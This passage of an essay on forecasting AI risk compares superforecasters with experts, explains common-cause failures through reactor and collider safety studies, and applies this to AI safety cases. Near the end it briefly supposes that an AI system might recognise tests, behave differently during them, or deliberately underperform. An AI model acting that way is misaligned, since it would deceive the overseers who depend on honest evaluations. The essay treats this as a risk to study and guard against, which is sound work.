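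The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Expecting slow change helped the superforecasters with climate technology. They predicted that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the experts predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Judged individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend forecast.

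### The institute's panels in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month instead of running a single tournament (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises the second survey, which 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered. Among other things, they estimated how likely AI was to solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics.

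Repeating a question shows how opinions change as AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the eighth survey, the panel again forecast how AI would affect society by 2040, as it first had in summer 2025. The panel also forecast when AGI would arrive and how METR's time horizons would grow in the near term.

Another dispute is about whether AI has caught up with the superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI models had matched them on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Dominus (2026) objects in *The Copier Line* that on questions taken from prediction markets, none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the market price they were given. A model that copied the price would therefore have done about as well as the best of them. Even if AI models really did equal superforecasters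 on such questions, that would reveal little about how well anyone can forecast events in 2100.

### Does underestimating AI discredit low estimates of risk?

There is a good argument that the superforecasters' errors on the AI tests bear on the sceptics' long-run forecasts. The errors were all in the same direction, and the sceptics in the 2023 project relied on the same general belief that the world changes slowly. If that belief has failed for AI's abilities, it deserves less trust as a reason to think that people will have centuries to adapt, because the expectation that AI won't displace humans until 2450 is also a forecast about speed.

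The counterargument is that low estimates of risk depend mostly on something other than doubt that AGI will arrive soon. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Assuming AGI by 2070 therefore raised the superforecasters' estimate about fourfold but left it at a sixth of the experts'. When superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's premises, they likewise doubted that AI would take power far more than they doubted that anyone would build it.

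The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The questions are a weak test of judgement about AI, because many of them concerned other subjects.

The missed forecasts are good evidence against the superforecasters' timelines but much weaker evidence against their view of what would happen after AGI arrives. A reader who initially trusts the two groups equally about the chance of extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070, would average their forecasts of 1% and 6% to get 3.5%. Applying the experts' full three-to-one advantage from the AI tests to this different question would raise the estimate only to 4.75%.

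More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the AI experts gave it 9%.

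## Shared causes of failure in reactor and collider safety assessments

Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of several stages rarely have data on how the stages affect one another. Engineers who assess nuclear reactors also multiply probabilities, but they can count how often pumps and valves fail, alone and together. They learned early that treating failures as independent can make an accident look far too unlikely.

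In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, hired a company to estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that the estimates ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. The commission recognised that a large part of the problem was that nobody knew how to estimate common causes of failure. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail because someone maintained both incorrectly.

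### How the Reactor Safety Study multiplied failures

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full attempt to calculate the risk of reactor accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission began the study, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published it. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of about 60 people that spent three years and $4 million on it.

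Rasmussen's team started with an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, then asked whether the station would still have electricity, whether the emergency cooling would work, and whether the containment building would hold. Each answer leads to a new branch of an event tree, and each path through the tree is a possible accident. If the failures on a path are independent, its probability is the product of their separate probabilities.

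Whole systems had rarely failed, so the team used fault trees to estimate their reliability from that of their parts. For example, the safety systems need both alternating and direct current. If each supply has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of losing at least one is about 0.2%. But the alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the station's own generators both fail, so the team multiplied the probabilities of those two failures.

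The final estimate was that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. With 100 reactors, that meant one chance in 200 each year.

The team warned of "serious errors" if analysts assumed that every failure was independent. Suppose the power has a 0.1% chance of failing and the emergency cooling has a 1% chance. Multiplying gives a 0.001% chance of losing both. But the cooling can't run without power, so the true chance is 0.1%, or 100 times higher. The team built such dependencies into its trees. It also looked for less obvious ones, such as an operator who could make the same mistake on several components, or a maintenance schedule that took several out of service together.

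### The Browns Ferry fire and the Lewis review

In March 1975, a few months before the final version appeared, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks, and the flame set fire to a foam seal around some cables, according to NRC staff. NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) reports that thousands of cables burned for about seven and a half hours, disabling all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor and many of those of a second.

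The plant had backup systems, but the builders had run their cables close together, breaking rules meant to keep one fire from disabling several systems. After five and a half hours the operators lost the last four of the reactor's eleven relief valves and could no longer keep the pressure low. The only pump that could still add water was a small one designed for another purpose. The operators repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

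The NRC later asked a panel of seven experts under the physicist Hal Lewis to review Rasmussen's work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) noted that nobody reading the study would have expected fire to be an important cause of accidents. They also criticised an appendix in which Rasmussen's team had calculated how close Browns Ferry came to a meltdown. The team had treated the loss of the last four valves as a random event that happens after five and a half hours on average, which implies a 63% chance that it would happen sooner. The panel remarked that, on the same reasoning, a car that has just run for 250 miles on a full tank has about a one-in-seven chance of going 500 miles on the next. The four valves were lost because they shared an air supply, which ran out because the operators used the valves so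 often.

The panel considered event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. But it criticized the study's "inadequate treatment of common cause failure" and thought the margins of error were much too narrow. It couldn't tell whether the overall estimate was too high or too low. Missing common causes made reactors look too safe, but the study also made them look too dangerous by giving little credit to people's ability to improvise, which had saved Browns Ferry, and by using many inputs influenced by regulators' habit of assuming the worst.

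Lewis and colleagues also explained why common causes are hard to learn about from experience. If an accident needs three independent failures, each with a probability of 1%, its probability is one in a million. For every such accident, the first two failures will occur together about 100 times without the third, which gives engineers many chances to notice the problem. A fire that causes all three at once may give no warning. Similarly, one event could disable several AI safeguards without warning, so a record of minor incidents that people handled well is less reassuring than it seems.

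In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The main cooling equipment had failed, and the backup pumps didn't work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. It was a small loss-of-coolant accident, a type Rasmussen's team had identified as more important than people had thought.

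The study's accident frequencies have held up better than the panel's criticism might suggest. Robert Budnitz, a panel member, said in 2015 that they were "more or less right". The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on work for the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the results were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. The industry had an interest in that conclusion, but Budnitz was not speaking as its advocate. An error in combining probabilities therefore doesn't establish that the final figure is wrong in the same direction, because other errors can offset it.

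### The beta-factor model

Engineers now usually estimate common-cause failures separately. In the simplest method, the beta-factor model, β is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. If two components each fail with probability p, then:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the chance that the common cause occurs. The second is the chance that both components fail independently. Suppose two backup pumps each fail 1% of the time, and 10% of those failures are shared. The chance that both fail is 0.1% plus 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.11%. If all failures were independent, it would be 0.01%, so sharing 10% of failures makes a double failure about eleven times as likely.

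| Number of backup pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000% |

Adding pumps beyond the second hardly helps, because the common cause disables them all. Halving the shared portion to 5% would help more, cutting the chance of losing two pumps to 0.06%. Similarly, a long list of safeguards against an AI disaster is little evidence of safety if one cause, such as a race that leads companies to ignore them, could defeat them all.

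The beta-factor model is crude because, as PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* explains, it assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group. The alpha model instead gives separate probabilities for exactly two components failing together, exactly three, and so on. Analysts also have to decide which components belong in a group. According to the NRC, these are usually components with a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

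Engineers can estimate β from operating records, but no comparable record exists for attempts to build superhuman AI. A forecaster who picked a β anyway would be unable to explain the choice. Lewis and colleagues' approach transfers better. They thought the main protection against common-cause failures was to deal with the events that start them, such as fires, earthquakes, floods and human error, most of which people can list. A forecaster can likewise name the shared cause and estimate its probability.

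### When correlation raises or lowers the answer

If two things tend to fail together, they also tend to succeed together. For two pumps:

P(both work) = 1 − 2p + P(both fail)

If each pump fails 1% of the time, both work 98.01% of the time when their failures are independent and 98.11% when a tenth of their failures are shared. Shared failures raise the chance that both pumps fail and the chance that both work by the same amount, and lower the chance that exactly one fails.

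Correlation between pump failures makes a reactor more dangerous, because the reactor is safe if at least one pump works. A conjunctive forecast needs every stage to succeed, so the same kind of correlation makes it more likely to come true.

The 1965 reactor estimates understated the chance of an accident, and Silver's six stages understated Trump's chance of winning the nomination. Both calculations can go wrong in the same way, because multiplying separate probabilities gives too low an answer whenever the events tend to happen together. Correlation between failures of Adelstein's five ways to avoid catastrophe therefore raises the risk, while correlation between successes in meeting Soares's requirements raises the chance of survival.

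When events make each other less likely, multiplying probabilities gives too high an answer. For example, a technical stall in AI makes a government slowdown less likely. Before correcting for correlation, a forecaster therefore has to check which events are in the product and whether they tend to occur together.

### Ten defeaters with one common cause

If a forecast has ten independent defeaters, each with a 10% chance of holding, it has a 35% chance of coming true. Suppose instead that the defeaters share a cause. There is a 20% chance that the world is in a bad state, in which each defeater has a 40% chance of holding. Otherwise, each has a 2.5% chance. The overall probability of each defeater is still 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%.

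Within each state the defeaters are independent. In the bad state the forecast comes true only if all ten fail to hold, and the chance of that is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. In the good state it is 0.975¹⁰, or 77.6%. The average, weighted by the probability of each state, is:

0.2 × 0.6% + 0.8 × 77.6% = 62%

The expected number of defeaters is still one, as it was when they were independent, but they now bunch together, averaging four in the bad state and a quarter of one in the good state. A forecast fails just as completely with one defeater as with four, so it is more likely to hold when defeaters bunch, because more futures have none.

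How far the answer rises depends on how different the two states are. In every row of this table the bad state has a probability of 20% and each defeater has an overall probability of 10%:

| Each defeater in the bad state | Each defeater in the good state | Forecast comes true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 35% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 43% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 62% |
| 50% | 0% | 80% |

Someone defending a confident forecast could choose the last row, just as a sceptic could choose the first. The figures for the two states therefore need reasons beyond the claim that the defeaters are "correlated".

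If the ten items were safeguards and a catastrophe required all ten to fail, the common cause would have the opposite effect, making the catastrophe more likely. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in 10 billion. With the 40% and 2.5% failure rates, they would all fail in about one case in 48,000, almost always in the bad state.

The common cause also changes how a forecaster should update over time. Suppose five of the defeaters can no longer happen. The chance of being in the bad state drops from 20% to about 2%, and the chance that the forecast comes true rises from 62% to 86%. With independent defeaters, it would rise from 35% to only 59%. A forecaster who has properly accounted for a common cause should therefore become noticeably more confident after each obstacle passes, as the prediction market did when Trump got through the early stages.

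### Using a common cause in a forecast

Suppose someone forecasts that AI will reach a certain level by 2030, and thinks a voluntary pause, a restrictive law or a loss of investment would prevent it. The forecaster can combine these defeaters in four steps:

1. Name a common cause. A serious AI accident could lead to all three, and the forecaster gives it a 25% chance.
2. Estimate each defeater in each state. After an accident, the forecaster gives the pause 50%, the law 40% and the loss of investment 30%. Without one, the figures are 4%, 4% and 6%.
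3. Combine the defeaters within each state, then average the results. The chance of avoiding all three is 21% after an accident and 87% otherwise, so the forecast has a 70% chance.
4. Compare this with a direct estimate of the whole event, made before the calculation if possible.

Averaging the two states for each defeater before multiplying would give 65%. The difference is only five percentage points because there are three defeaters instead of ten. With a short list, leaving out an important defeater may be a bigger mistake than ignoring correlation.

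The common cause should be one that people could recognise without knowing whether the forecast came true. "Things go badly for AI" is a poor choice, because a forecaster would count any failure as an example of it. A cause with a known mechanism is better, such as the air supply that the valves shared at Browns Ferry. If two causes matter, the forecaster needs four states, one for each combination of present and absent.

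If the probability of each stage is already conditional on the earlier stages, as Carlsmith intended for his premises, adjusting for a common cause would count the dependence between stages twice.

If the direct estimate in the fourth step is 40% and the calculation gives 70%, averaging them would hide the inconsistency. The forecaster may have left defeaters off the list, or may have had a different event in mind when making the direct estimate. The gap is useful because it prompts a search for the error, which could be in either figure.

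### A flaw in the argument as a shared defeater

One defeater can affect every stage at once, which is that the whole argument is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observed that a calculated risk is really the probability of a disaster if the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

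Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand that the disaster happens. The reader's probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

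The correction can also lower a forecast. Two people might forecast the same AI catastrophe, one at 0.1% and the other at 99%. Each accepts a 10% chance that their own argument is flawed, and each would put the probability of catastrophe at 20% if it was.

| Forecast if the argument is sound | Calculation | Forecast after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% | 2.1% |
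| 99% | 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 20% | 91.1% |

The first forecast rises 21-fold. In the second, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 1% to 8.9%. Someone who already said 20% would not need to change their forecast.

If a forecaster added "the argument is sound" to the list as another stage, 0.1% would become 0.09%, so doubt about the argument would make the forecast more extreme. This is a mistake because a flaw in the argument is an undercutting defeater, which doesn't prevent the catastrophe.

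Ord and colleagues divided flaws into three kinds. The underlying theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing that radioactivity heats it. The model can leave something out. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers ignored reactions involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. The calculation can also contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric.

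Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1–2% of drug doses are wrong. Forecasts about AI depend on less established theory than physics or medicine does, so a 10% chance of a serious flaw would be a low estimate for most of them.

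### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their idea on experiments that some people feared might destroy the Earth. One worry was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe and that stars have survived them. From this they calculated a risk below two in a billion per year.

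The collider's safety argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 0.01% chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk of disaster. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real flaw in the argument. Even in a universe where such disasters were common, anyone assessing the risk would live on a planet that had been lucky enough to survive, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

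Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the calculation and found an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. Their discovery supports the claim that expert safety arguments contain flaws other experts miss. But it also shows that a flawed argument can still reach the right conclusion, so P(X|not A) may be very small.

The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider was that its collisions would create a black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this fear in 2008 with three arguments. Several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would vanish almost at once. If it didn't vanish, it probably couldn't lose its electric charge either, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If both arguments failed, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that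 astronomers can still see.

A catastrophe would require all three arguments to fail, so they are much stronger together than a chain of 30 steps that must all be right. But like backup pumps, the arguments can fail from a shared cause. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. If a tenth of their possible errors are shared, perhaps because the arguments rely on the same ideas about gravity, that chance rises to about one in a thousand.

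Ord and colleagues also calculated how sure people would need to be that the collider was safe. Suppose society would accept an experiment with an expected toll of 1,000 deaths. Destroying the Earth would then have killed 6.5 billion people, so its probability would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and called for further analysis before the collider started. It has since run for years without a disaster, as we would expect whether the risk was one in a billion or one in a thousand.

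### What to assume if the argument is wrong

One objection is that nobody knows P(X|not A). Ord and colleagues agree that it is the hardest term to estimate, and they say they have very little idea of its value for the collider. The low forecast of 0.1% rises to 2.1% only because the forecaster chose 20% for this term. Choosing 1% would have given 0.19%, and choosing 50% would have given 5.1%.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives a reason to doubt that any single number is right. In his example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder. The accusation supports the man's guilt to a degree of 80%, but the remaining 20% doesn't support his innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, the jury has learned nothing.

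Lohn prefers to report two numbers. "Belief" measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and "plausibility" is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it. For the forecaster who says 0.1% and accepts a 10% chance of a flaw, belief in catastrophe is 0.09% and plausibility is 10.09%. For the one who says 99%, the figures are 89.1% and 99.1%. With a single argument, the two numbers are the lowest and highest values P(X) can take, though Lohn warns that this need not hold when analysts combine conflicting sources.

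Sometimes the range is enough for a decision. If a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 0.05%, both forecasters should support it. If it is worth taking only above 1%, the first forecaster's range doesn't settle the matter, and the forecaster still has to choose, even without estimating P(X|not A). A reasonable starting estimate for P(X|not A) is the probability the forecaster would have given before hearing the argument, or the average given by informed people who reject it. This is still a judgement, but other people can examine it. Someone who reports only 0.1% has in effect assumed that the risk would be the same even if the argument were wrong, usually without defending that assumption.

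Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can be completely certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a mechanism by which it could, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. They also consider that their own argument might be wrong. If there were a 90% chance that people should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% chance that the argument is right would still raise the risk to about one in 10 million.

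### Defeaters in AI safety cases

Companies that build advanced AI face the same problem when they argue that a system is safe to release. Barrett and colleagues found that an argument with seven required components needs 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall, assuming the components are independent. They suggested that several different arguments for the same claim might make such confidence easier to reach, as at the Large Hadron Collider.

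The beta-factor model roughly indicates how different the arguments must be. Suppose a developer supports one component with two arguments, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. If the arguments share 10% of that doubt, both are wrong 0.7% of the time, which just meets the required 99.3% confidence. If they share 30%, confidence in the component falls to 98.4%, and overall confidence across seven such components is only 89%. Two tests of an AI system could easily share that much doubt, for instance if the system could recognise both as tests and behave differently during them.

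Developers can't investigate every doubt at once, so Barrett and colleagues proposed ranking defeaters by four factors:

- how much the defeater would reduce confidence in the main claim
- how much it would damage the logic of the argument
- how likely it is to turn out to be correct
- how much work it would take to resolve

If two doubts are equally likely and damaging, a team should check the one that takes a week before the one that takes a year. Teams would rank doubts better if they also considered shared causes. For example, the single doubt that an AI system deliberately underperforms in tests would, if correct, weaken every component that relies on test results.

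Barrett and colleagues estimated the probabilities by adapting the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. They had language models play the experts. Other people can repeat this procedure, which is difficult with a human panel, but that doesn't make the estimates accurate. If the same model plays all the experts, its mistakes are a common cause of error in their estimates, so their agreement adds little evidence.

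For a similar reason, Barrett and colleagues wanted people outside the company to search for defeaters. Developers have blind spots about their own systems, and a blind spot can affect both which doubts they list and how seriously they take them. Outsiders whose task is to find flaws are less likely to share those blind spots.

Barrett and colleagues distinguished a safety claim from confidence in it. A weather forecaster who predicts sunshine, knowing that such predictions are wrong one time in 20, has 95% confidence in the prediction. A developer can make a strong claim, such as that a system poses no cyber risk, with fairly low confidence, or a weaker claim about the probability of serious damage with higher confidence. Safety standards for car electronics and aircraft software help engineers decide how much assurance is enough, but advanced AI had no such standard in 2025. Barrett and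 colleagues found credible numbers very difficult to produce, but thought the attempt improved the safety case.

Lohn's approach would further divide confidence into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. The concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project gave a median risk of 25%. That could mean 25% support for catastrophe, 75% against and no ignorance, or 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, because the evidence is divided one to three in both cases. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't. An expert who answers 0.1% and 0.3% has good reason to look for more evidence before defending 25%.
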